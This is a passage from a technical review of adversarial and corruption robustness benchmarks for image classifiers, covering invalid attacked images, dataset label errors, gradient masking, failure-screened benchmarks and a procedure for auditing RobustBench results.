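$$x_1=\frac{z}{2}\qquad\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}z & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)\\ -z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

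People judge the class by the sign of x₁. In the real world, k is large and x₂ is nearly useless for predicting the class. Collecting a tidy dataset filters out odd examples, which brings k close to 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time. An attack with a budget of 0.99 can change every example's true class by pushing x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, but it can't change the sign of x₂, which starts at +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore has about 95% robust accuracy at this budget.

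Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is such a feature in MNIST. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good clue within the dataset, and perturbations of 0.4 don't change it much.

A limit of 0.4 is about 102/255, nearly thirteen times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Nobody has shown that a top CIFAR-10 network's score is inflated in this way at the standard budget.

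### How the order of models can change

In the CIFAR-10 top ten on RobustBench, neighbouring models differ by less than one percentage point in robust accuracy, except for the second and third, which are 1.51 points apart. The whole top ten spans 6.40 points, from 73.71% to 67.31%, while invalid images make up 7.27% of the test set for the leading model.

Sampling error is much smaller. The standard error of a score of 73.71% on 10,000 images is

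$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7371\times0.2629}{10000}}\approx0.44\ \text{points}$$

The standard error of the gap between two models can be smaller still, because both are tested on the same images and only those where one model succeeds and the other fails contribute. With 1,000 such images, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.32 points, and the 0.61 points between first and second place would be about two standard errors. A larger test set would reduce this uncertainty, but not the error from invalid images.

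Even an error of several points leaves the ranking unchanged if every model fails on the same number of invalid images, because removing those images would divide all the scores by the same number. But AutoAttack generates a new set of perturbed images for each model, so the number of invalid ones can differ.

Let v be the share of a model's failures that are invalid. Then q = v(1 − R), and the accuracy on valid images is

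$$a=\frac{R}{1-v\,(1-R)}$$

With invented figures, a modest difference in v is enough to reverse the order:

| | Reported accuracy | Invalid share of failures | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | 28% | 79.8% |
| Model B | 73% | 35% | 80.6% |

The margin is narrower for the real top two. The leader has 727 invalid images among 2,629 failures, or 27.7%. The second-placed network has 2,690 failures at its best known score of 73.10%. It would move ahead if at least 804 of them (29.9%) were invalid, only 77 more than the leader has. Slightly stricter raters could easily produce that difference. The fifth-placed network would need 1,107 invalid images, or 38% of its failures, which is much less likely.

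There is no particular reason to think that first and second place should be swapped, though. The second network is the first with an added operation, so attacks on the two probably produce similar images. A reversal is more plausible between networks with different designs or training. If attacks on more human-like networks produce more invalid images, the benchmark penalises those networks. A new method that improved a classifier's agreement with people could then gain less on the leaderboard than it should.

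No published audit seems to have counted invalid images for several models on the same benchmark, so nobody knows whether any two places on RobustBench should change. The nearest evidence comes from MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues compared several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled:

| Classifier | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
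| Undefended | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, a published defence | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of it | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

All four models classify 99% of clean digits correctly. A robustness ranking would put the undefended network last, but on the relabelled digits it comes first at both budgets. Binary-ABS had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled digits. The agreement percentages come from a few dozen digits at most, which test only one kind of mistake. They show that the order can reverse when the budget is large enough to change the correct label of many images, but they are much weaker evidence about budgets of 8/255.

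Reznik and colleagues found that agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% across 17 robust ImageNet models from RobustBench, though they didn't count invalid images. They correlated two measures of agreement with model size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. The six correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With 17 models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, if models with similar robust accuracy differ this much in their agreement with people, their shares of invalid failures probably differ too.

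The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models at many budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under the l2 limit, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under l-infinity. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single budget.

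Scoring models by the area under the accuracy curve solves one problem but probably worsens the distortion from invalid images. The curve continues until the perturbation is large enough to defeat every model on every image, and many images stop showing their labelled class long before that point. A model can therefore gain area by keeping its answer on images that people would relabel, as the MNIST classifiers did. The part of the curve below the standard budget is less affected, because smaller perturbations change the class of fewer images.

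### Attacks that are too weak

Robustness researchers have worried much more about scores that are too high because the attack missed adversarial perturbations than about invalid images. In Croce and Hein's retest of 49 published defences, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than 30 points in eight cases.

MeanSparse, the operation in the second-placed CIFAR-10 network, is a recent and milder example. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert it into a network after training. For each channel of internal features, it compares a value z with the channel's average μ and standard deviation σ over the training set:

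$$z_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Small deviations from the average disappear. Amini and colleagues argue that these deviations carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. However, the output is constant for these small deviations, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show a gradient-based attacker which way to push the features. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this effect, known as gradient masking.

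Amini and colleagues report that attacks adapted to MeanSparse lowered the modified network's score only slightly and left it well ahead of the original. On RobustBench, an adapted attack puts it below the original, and two other entries show the same pattern:

| Addition | Original network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
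| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seems to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack but lower it under a better attack. For the neural ODE block, which replaces part of the network with a differential equation, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was 7.08 points too high. Attackers found the error by testing perturbations made for the original network on the modified one.

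These networks are unusual, and AutoAttack misses little on conventional ones under l-infinity. Scionis and colleagues compared its curve of robust accuracy with the lowest curve that a large pool of attacks could reach, on a scale where 100% means no gap. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9% on their 30 models, none of which used MeanSparse. The pool could miss the same perturbations as AutoAttack, so this doesn't prove that the remaining gap is small. But for most of the leaderboard, invalid images probably cause more error than missed perturbations.

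The choice of attack library can also affect the reported accuracy. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues rated different libraries' versions of APGD, the gradient attack that AutoAttack relies on, on a similar scale. On CIFAR-10 one version scored 90.9% and another 26%. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone who used the weaker version could report a high robust accuracy for a classifier that a proper attack would break.

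A dispute over a defence that combines a network's predictions at several resolutions involved errors in both directions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests show strong gradient masking, so the defence's original score was unreliable. The defence's loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to find a successful perturbation. A stronger attack then brought the accuracy close to zero.

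That result was wrong as well. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, shows in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that a bug caused it. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the previous round's output instead of the clean image, so the perturbation could grow by 8/255 each round, up to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. With the 8/255 limit enforced, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but he tested a stronger version of the defence than the attackers had, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even his figure may be too low, because some of the perturbations that still succeeded also changed what people saw.

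Missed perturbations and invalid images can partly cancel. Let m be the share of test images on which a valid perturbation defeats the classifier but the attack finds nothing. Let u be the share that counts as failures only because of an invalid perturbation. Then

$$R=T+m-u$$

R can be close to T because both errors are small or because two large errors offset each other, and R alone is not enough to tell which. A better attack reduces m but may leave u unchanged or increase it, because every additional image it breaks lowers R, whether or not the image is valid.

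For the leading network with MeanSparse, the adapted attack gives 73.10% and AutoAttack gives 75.28%. If the adapted attack missed nothing, m is 0 and T is 73.10% plus u. T is then closer to AutoAttack's figure if u is more than 1.09 points, or about 110 test images. In that case, the weaker attack would have given the more accurate score by luck. It would still have given a misleading comparison with the original network, because gradient masking inflated only the MeanSparse network's score.

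## Wrong labels that were there before the attack

Some images are invalid before any attack because the dataset labels them wrongly. These errors are rare in CIFAR-10 and can explain only a small part of the 727 invalid images in the human study. They are far more common in ImageNet, and they are concentrated in benchmarks that keep only the images models get wrong. Benchmarks made of blurred, distorted or generated images have a related problem, since their labels are often assigned without anyone checking what the final image shows.

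### Error rates in the common test sets

Checking every label in a large test set is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to flag images whose stored label it rated much less likely than some other class. Five crowd workers then compared each flagged image with examples of both classes and said whether it showed the stored class, the predicted class, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five chose the stored class.

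On CIFAR-10, the classifier flagged 275 test images, and the workers rejected the labels of 54. That is 0.54% of the test set, a lower bound because the workers never saw the other 9,725 images. "Wrong" describes some of the 54 labels only loosely. A majority agreed on a replacement class for 18 images. For four, a majority saw neither the labeled class nor the proposed replacement, and the remaining 32 had no majority.

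CIFAR-10H provides a second estimate, based on roughly 50 human votes for every test image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts a label as wrong when the most common vote is for another class. By that rule, 0.8% of the labels are wrong, or about 80 images.

ImageNet's labels are much worse, partly because its creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that a label can look plausible until the viewer sees the alternatives. One picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Many pictures also contain several objects, but the label names only one.

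Two teams have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most research uses as the test set. Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from six models and asked five raters whether each was present in the image. When all six models agreed with the original label, they kept it without asking the raters, which left 24,889 images to check. The resulting labels, called ReaL, would therefore miss an error that all six models had learned to repeat. The raters accepted no label for 3,163 images.

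Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing and named its class, and they could consult model suggestions. According to their new labels, ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images have more than one correct label, and 3.8% contain nothing from any ImageNet class. Guo gets an error rate of 11.1% from the same annotations after excluding images that the annotators were unsure about and treating duplicate classes as equivalent.

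| Test set | Source of the check | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10H, most common vote | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | 5.83% |
| ImageNet | ReImageNet, as counted by Guo | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | ReaL, as counted by Guo | 15.7% |

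The ImageNet figures are uncertain because ReImageNet and ReaL often disagree about which labels are wrong. They agree on whether the label is right for 86% of images, but most of those are images whose label both accept. Both reject the labels of 3,008 images, while ReImageNet alone rejects another 2,402 and ReaL alone another 4,448. They therefore agree on only 31% of the labels that at least one of them rejects. The error rate is 6% if we count only the labels that both reject, and 20% if we count every label that either rejects.

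A stricter test, which counts a label as wrong only if no annotator thought it was present, gives an even lower number. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports 150 such labels among 10,000 images. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors that Northcutt and colleagues counted, 597 are images that a majority of reviewers said showed both classes, so the stored labels were incomplete rather than false.

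### Why wrong labels collect among the failures

Let π be the share of all test images with a wrong label, f the share of all test images that a classifier fails on, and c the share of the mislabelled images that it fails on. A test set of n images has πn mislabelled ones, of which πcn are failures. There are fn failures in total. The share of failures with a wrong label, θ, is therefore

$$\theta=\frac{\pi c n}{f n}=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

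Wrong labels are overrepresented among the failures whenever c is larger than f, meaning the classifier fails more often on mislabelled images than on images in general. We should expect this, since correctly recognising a mislabelled image counts as a failure.

In Guo's figures, an ordinary ResNet-50 fails on 23.5% of clean ImageNet images. Of those failures, 27.6% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. So c, the share of wrongly labelled images it fails on, is 0.276 × 0.235 / 0.111, or 58%, while it fails on only about 19% of the correctly labelled images.

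The value of c is 58%, not close to 100%, because the network gives the stored label on the other 42% of mislabelled images, even though people reject it. Labelling mistakes have patterns, and the training set contains the same ones, so a network can learn to repeat them. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels better than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels worse. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern on pictures with several objects. Two strong models matched the stored label on 71% of "desktop computer" images. A model choosing at random among the correct labels would match it on 30%, because a monitor, a keyboard and a desk are usually there too.

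An attack can only increase c, because every clean failure remains a failure. How much it increases c on CIFAR-10 hardly matters for the leading network, because even the maximum gives a small answer. With 0.8% of labels wrong and 26.29% of images failing,

$$\theta\le\frac{0.008\times 1}{0.2629}\approx 3.0\%$$

That is about 80 of the 2,629 failures, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them (27.7%) invalid. Even if the network failed on every image that CIFAR-10's human votes suggest is mislabelled, and the raters rejected every one, label errors would account for only 11% of the invalid images. Some of the rest may still be images that the attack never altered, but they would have to be hard to make out rather than mislabelled in this sense.

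Label errors are a bigger issue among the network's failures on clean images, where they could account for up to 80 of the 632 failures, or about 13%.

The share also grows as f shrinks. This table gives the upper limit on θ, assuming that the classifier fails on as many mislabelled images as it can:

| Share of test images that fail | CIFAR-10 (π = 0.8%) | CIFAR-100 (π = 5.85%) | ImageNet (π = 11.1%) |
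|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 14.6% | 27.8% |
| 26.29% | 3.0% | 22.3% | 42.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 58.5% | 100% |

If a CIFAR-10 network reached 90% robust accuracy, existing label errors would account for up to 8% of its failures, which is noticeable but modest. On ImageNet, the problem is already serious at failure rates that robust networks could plausibly have. If a network failed on 40% of ImageNet images under attack, wrong labels could account for up to 28% of its failures, or 16% if c stayed at ResNet-50's 58%. Nobody seems to have counted the label errors among networks' failures under AutoAttack on ImageNet, so the value of c under attack is unknown.

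If no perturbation changed what an image shows, θ would be 100% for a classifier that always agrees with careful viewers. Real networks can score higher than such a classifier by reproducing wrong labels. A CIFAR-10 network with 99.5% clean accuracy differs from the stored label on only 50 test images, so it must give the stored label on at least 30 of the 80 images where the most common human vote disagrees with it. The human vote may be wrong on some of those, since the images are only 32 pixels wide, but on the rest the network matches the label by giving the wrong answer.

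Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, which causes a further problem that none of these rates include. Suppose a picture shows a desk with a monitor on it, and the stored label is "desk". If an attack changes the classifier's answer to "monitor", the benchmark counts a failure, although the new answer is also correct. The label is correct and the image is readable, so an oracle that returns a single class can't describe the case. An auditor of ImageNet needs an oracle that returns the set of classes present, and should check whether the set contains the stored label and whether it contains the classifier's answer.

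### Images that every model gets wrong

Researchers often examine only the images a classifier gets wrong, as in the CIFAR-10 human study, and some build whole benchmarks this way. Guo uses the term "failure screen" for a rule that keeps only the images that chosen models get wrong. The formula implies that strict screens, which make f very small, should collect label errors unless c falls just as fast.

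To measure this, Guo ran 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation images, where the two relabellings show which labels are wrong. Sixty-seven were conventional networks trained on ImageNet's labels, 22 were trained to match images with text, and 14 were pretrained on much larger collections and then adapted to ImageNet. Guo used 66 of the first group to build 482 screens and kept the other two groups for testing. Some screens required more models to fail, and others required one model to fail on more views of the same picture.

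The strictest multi-model screen kept the 1,892 images (3.8% of the set) that all 66 networks got wrong. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of them, and 61% of those had a wrong label. Under ReaL, the share was 69%. Based on these counts, about 21% of all mislabelled images are misclassified by all 66 networks, compared with 1.6% of correctly labelled ones.

Most of the other survivors were also poor examples of hard images. A further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 networks could name, which is presumably what someone building a hard benchmark wants. For 71% of the survivors, at least one network had named something that was in the picture.

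A strict failure screen in effect detects label errors, but the images it flags are kept rather than removed. Guo checked this by ranking the images by the networks' average confidence in the stored label, a common way to look for label errors. Guo took as many of the lowest-confidence images as the screen had kept, and 58% of them had wrong labels, a slightly lower rate than among the images the screen kept.

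### How well one curve predicts the error rate

Across 462 of the screens (all except those that used a grid of zoomed crops), Guo fitted a power law that links c to f:

$$\log c=0.259+0.528\log f\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\pi\,e^{0.259}\,f^{-0.472}$$

The logarithms are natural. Because the exponent 0.528 is less than 1, c falls more slowly than f. When a stricter screen halves the number of survivors, about 69% of the mislabelled ones remain, so the error rate rises by a factor of 1.39. For the single ResNet-50, with f = 0.235, the formula gives 28.5%, close to the measured 27.6%. For the screen of all 66 networks it gives about 68%, which is too high. Over the 462 screens, the formula is off by 1.4 percentage points on average.

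Guo's main predictions use a separate version of the curve for each way of tightening a screen. These predictions have an average error of 2.4 points on screens built from the two held-back groups of models. That is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the type of model, but these screens used the same 50,000 pictures.

Guo also applied the selection rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's own validation images. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures that four models fail on. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures that CLIP, a widely used image–text model, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. Guo then tried new screens on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected pictures that other researchers had relabelled.

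| Rule and images | Images kept | Predicted wrong labels | Measured wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule, ImageNet | 10.8% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule, ImageNet | 3.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule, 200 ImageNet classes | 2.3% | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| One ResNet-50 fails, ImageNet-V2 | 36.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% |
| At least 50 of 66 networks fail, ImageNet-V2 | 20.6% | 33.5% | 42.8% |
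| All 66 networks fail, ImageNet-V2 | 7.3% | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The ImageNet-A prediction is far too high, and Guo traces this to the limit on which answers the model may give. ImageNet-A uses only 200 of the 1,000 classes and ignores the model's scores for the rest. This limit reduces the share of images that the rule keeps from 6.9% to 2.3%, but the share of wrong labels among them barely changes (from 28% to 24%), because the limit excludes correctly and wrongly labelled images at about the same rate. The screen therefore looks three times as strict but is no better at picking out label errors.

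As the screens get stricter, the curve errs in the other direction on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10, with an average error of 10.1 points on CIFAR-10. The strictest CIFAR-10 screens keep between 13 and 36 images, and about half of these are mislabelled, although fewer than 1% of the labels in the full test set are wrong. The most accurate CIFAR-10 models almost never misclassify a correctly labelled image, so nearly every image they misclassify is suspect. The curve's error is smaller, at 3.4 points, on screens from less accurate CIFAR-10 networks.

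All of these models were tested on unattacked images, so the curve shouldn't be used to predict label errors among failures under AutoAttack. An attack makes a network fail on many correctly labelled images, so wrong labels make up a smaller share of its failures. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, that share can be at most 3.8 times the rate in the whole test set. Wrong labels would be more concentrated among images that defeat many robust networks at once. If 2% of CIFAR-10 defeated every model on the leaderboard, up to 40% of those images could be label errors. Anyone who studies the images no defence can handle should check their labels before drawing conclusions about defences.

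### What audits of ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A found

Applying a benchmark's selection rule to other images doesn't show how many wrong labels the published benchmark has, because its builders usually clean up by hand the images that pass the rule. Guo therefore also audited two of the released sets.

About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,646 of them to their originals by comparing thumbnails, and ReImageNet had a definite annotation for 5,464. For 32% of those, none of ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers matched an object in the picture. ImageNet-Hard's builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. They didn't describe how they made that estimate, so it is hard to tell whether they missed errors or used a more forgiving definition of a wrong label.

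Among the matched images, 28.1% of the distorted copies have no correct answer, compared with 33.5% of the unaltered copies. The formula suggests that this is because distortion makes a model fail on more correctly labelled pictures, so a smaller part of its failures comes from bad labels. But the 28.1% describes the original scenes, so it leaves out any picture in which the distortion itself hid the object.

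The other half of ImageNet-Hard consists mostly of sketches and photographs from ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. One volunteer labelled 200 of these images without seeing any model's answer, could decide on 143, and judged the existing label wrong on 41% of those. The rate was 34% for sketches and 66% for ObjectNet. ObjectNet's labels come from the way its photographs were taken, so many of the labels judged wrong may be correct for objects that a viewer can't recognise from that angle. Guo weights the two halves by size and estimates that 36% of the whole benchmark has a wrong label, or 44% after allowing for errors that the volunteer missed.

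ImageNet-A came out much better. The same volunteer checked 200 images, marked 60 as unclear, and found wrong labels on 10% of the other 140, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 16%. The rate is 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole and 6.5% for the 200 classes that ImageNet-A uses, so ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels. This fits how it was built, since people selected clear pictures of a single object after the screen. The estimate is not very precise, however, because the rate across all 200 images could be anywhere from 7%, if every unclear image is labeled correctly, to 37%, if none are.

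Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in derived benchmarks without any new human labels. They took the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and measured how often that shared answer was wrong. On ImageNet, judged by ReImageNet's labels and limited to ImageNet-A's classes, it was wrong 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A, judged by that benchmark's own labels, it was "wrong" 14.80% of the time. They attribute the difference to bad labels:

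$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3541\approx 433\ \text{images}$$

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A's 7,500. The same method gives 4.4% for ImageNet-V2 and 5.6% for ImageNet-Sketch.

Volkov and colleagues present these as lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only if the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets. ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen because they are difficult, so the models may well agree on more wrong answers there. Part of the gap may also come from scoring, since ReImageNet accepts any object in the picture as correct and most derived benchmarks accept only one. The estimate for ImageNet-A is at least compatible with the volunteer's 10%.

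### Blurred and noisy images that keep the old label

Corruption benchmarks make new test images by damaging existing ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. They made CIFAR-10-C the same way. Each damaged image keeps its original label.

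ImageNet-C repeats each wrong label from the original images 75 times, once for every combination of corruption and severity. The share of wrong labels among its 3.75 million images is therefore the same as among the 50,000 originals, even though its size makes it look like a very thorough test.

The damage can also hide the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its severity, and that fog obscures an object's class more often than a brightness change does. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible.

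The best evidence on what people can still recognise comes from Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They showed 7,718 people pictures with 14 kinds of corruption, each for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among 16 broad categories. They measured the damage with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's information a viewer could still extract:

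$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

Damage is measured on a scale from 0, meaning no loss, to 1, meaning nothing is left. For every corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly at first and then much faster past a turning point, which was about 0.8 for noise. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the damage exceeded 0.85.

ImageNet-C's noisy pictures almost certainly go past that turning point. Shen and colleagues divided the scale into 40 equal steps and found that ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers 43.6% of them, with almost nothing below 0.5. The range from 0.5 to 0.8 is only 30% of the scale, so a good part of the rest of the covered steps must lie above 0.8. No ImageNet-C picture with defocus blur goes above 0.8, but people may stop recognizing objects at a different point under blur than under noise. *A Study and Comparison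 of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reports that human accuracy, 92.9% on clean images, drops faster under blur than under noise, and that the opposite is true for networks.

Shen and colleagues plot their curves against Δ_v, so none of this gives human accuracy at each of ImageNet-C's severity levels. The conditions of their experiment also differ from those of a validity audit. People with unlimited time would probably recognise more images, while people choosing among 1,000 fine-grained classes would recognise fewer.

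For CIFAR-10-C, a classifier can provide a rough check on whether the corrupted images are still recognizable. In an example in the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues test four networks on 1,000 images with fog at severity 5. The ordinary network gets 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained ones get between 22.0% and 38.8%. At least 74% of the images must therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. Unreadable images could explain errors on at most the 25.6% that the ordinary network missed, so most of the robust networks' errors are failures of the networks themselves.

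A network can correctly classify a picture that people can't read. Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected about 83,000 human answers on twelve kinds of degraded image. People did better than three standard networks on nearly all of them, but networks trained on a particular distortion consistently did better than people on that distortion. A picture that nobody can read is invalid by the oracle condition, even though the network's correct answer isn't luck and the label is still true of the scene that the camera recorded. Keeping such pictures is defensible in a benchmark meant to test whether a system can recognise objects through heavy noise, but not in one meant to compare networks with human vision. An attack at 8/255 differs from random noise because it pushes the picture towards another class, whereas random noise mostly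 just removes information.

Unreadable pictures lower every score, and how they affect comparisons depends on the formula. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's total error by that of AlexNet, an older network:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here E is the error rate on corruption c at severity s. Suppose that 20% of the pictures are unreadable and every network gets them wrong, and that on the rest AlexNet is wrong 80% of the time and a newer network 40%. The newer network would score 50% on the readable pictures alone, but its score on the full set is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or 62%, so the unreadable pictures make its improvement look smaller. In RobustBench's plain average, each severity level counts for a fifth. If 30% of the pictures were unreadable at severity 5 and none at the lower levels, a network limited to human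 vision could reach at most 94% accuracy.

### A needless resize

Preprocessing errors can change a corruption score even when the labels are correct. Until May 2022, RobustBench enlarged each ImageNet-C image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cropped it to the central 224 by 224. This is standard for ordinary ImageNet photographs, but ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224. The crop removed about 23% of each image's area, and the enlargement blended neighbouring pixels, which would have softened noise and other fine damage. When Croce and colleagues removed the resizing and cropping, the top two entries on the ImageNet corruption leaderboard swapped places.

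They don't report how much the scores changed, and there is no reason to think many objects disappeared with the edges. But every network was tested on slightly different images from those the leaderboard described, and the difference was enough to determine which one ranked first. Checking the labels would not have revealed this, so an auditor has to look at the pixels that reach the classifier.

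### Generated images

A generated benchmark gets its labels from the instructions given to the image generator. If the prompt asks for a backpack in a kitchen, the picture is labelled "backpack" even if the generator didn't draw one that people would recognise. The base error rate π is then the generator's failure rate, which depends on the generator, the prompts and the classes. It can be very high, as it was for the altered house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's tests.

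Keeping only the images that models get wrong raises the share of wrong labels, for the same reason as with photographs. Suppose a generator draws the wrong thing in 5% of its images. Suppose also that the filter keeps 10.8% of all the images, as ImageNet-D's rule did on ImageNet, and 80% of the wrongly drawn ones. Then 0.05 × 0.8 / 0.108, or 37%, of the images in the finished benchmark would have wrong labels unless someone removed those images.

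These figures for the generator are invented, and ImageNet-D's real error rate may be much lower. Guo measured the 41.4% by running its rule on ImageNet's photographs, so it includes ImageNet's labelling mistakes but none of the generator's. It also doesn't account for the manual curation of the released set. To find the real rate, people would have to label a sample of the generated pictures without seeing the prompts.

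## How to audit a benchmark for invalid images

Attacked pictures need blind labelling as well as generated ones, because a RobustBench score depends on thousands of attacked pictures that usually nobody has looked at. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish robustness testing, which means observing how a system behaves under stated conditions, from auditing, which means judging whether those observations support the conclusion drawn from them. For RobustBench, AutoAttack is the test. The audit described here uses the leading CIFAR-10 network as its example.

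### Checking the files

The auditor runs AutoAttack on the model and records each test image's position in the test set, its stored label, its clean and attacked pixel values, the model's prediction for each version, and which attack succeeded, if any. The simplest way to learn which attack succeeded is to run the four attacks one at a time in the standard order, each on only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

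Several checks then need no human judgement. For the leading network, the results should be close to these:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.68% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 73.71%, give or take a few images |
| Images identical to the clean version | About 8,003 |
| Altered images | About 1,997 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 8/255, or 0.03137 |
| Lowest and highest pixel value | No lower than 0 and no higher than 1 |

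Clean accuracy is the quickest test of label order. If the labels were shifted by one position, it would drop to about 10%, which is chance level. If only the attacked images were shifted, the budget check would fail, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by far more than eight steps in at least one pixel.

When a benchmark doesn't record which original each image came from, the thumbnail comparison that Guo used on ImageNet-Hard can identify it. Guo counted an image as an unchanged copy if its 32 by 32 thumbnail had a correlation above 0.95 with the original's, and as a distorted copy if the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.95. For 99% of the matches, the best candidate's correlation was more than 0.05 higher than the runner-up's, which left little doubt about which original was correct.

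The file format also matters because JPEG compression alters the whole picture. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that saving scanned documents as JPEGs at a quality setting of 95 changed pixel values by 0.31 steps on average, even in regions that nobody had edited. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this but still rounds each value to a whole number of steps.

Rounding can't push a change past a budget of exactly 8/255, because the clean values are already whole numbers and a change of at most eight steps rounds to at most eight. But it can still undo an attack. A change of 3.4 steps becomes 3, for example, and small shifts like this across 3,072 values may move the image back across the boundary between two classes. FAB's minimal changes are probably the most vulnerable, whereas APGD pushes many values to the edge of the budget, where rounding doesn't change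 them.

The auditor should reload every saved file and run the classifier on it again, because rounding to 8-bit values can remove the failure. If the classifier now predicts the stored label, the file no longer shows the failure that the unrounded image did, and the auditor should count that image separately. People can still judge these images, because an ordinary screen shows 8-bit values anyway, but a large number of them would mean that the reported score depends on perturbations too fine to store in an image file.

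### Choosing the images

Labelling all 10,000 images several times is expensive, so most audits will use a sample. The failures fall into two groups, the 632 clean images that the network misclassified and the 1,997 images that it misclassified only after an attack. A random sample of 300 failures in the same proportions has 72 from the first group and 228 from the second. Recording each image's group lets the auditor separate invalid images that the attack created from those already in the dataset.

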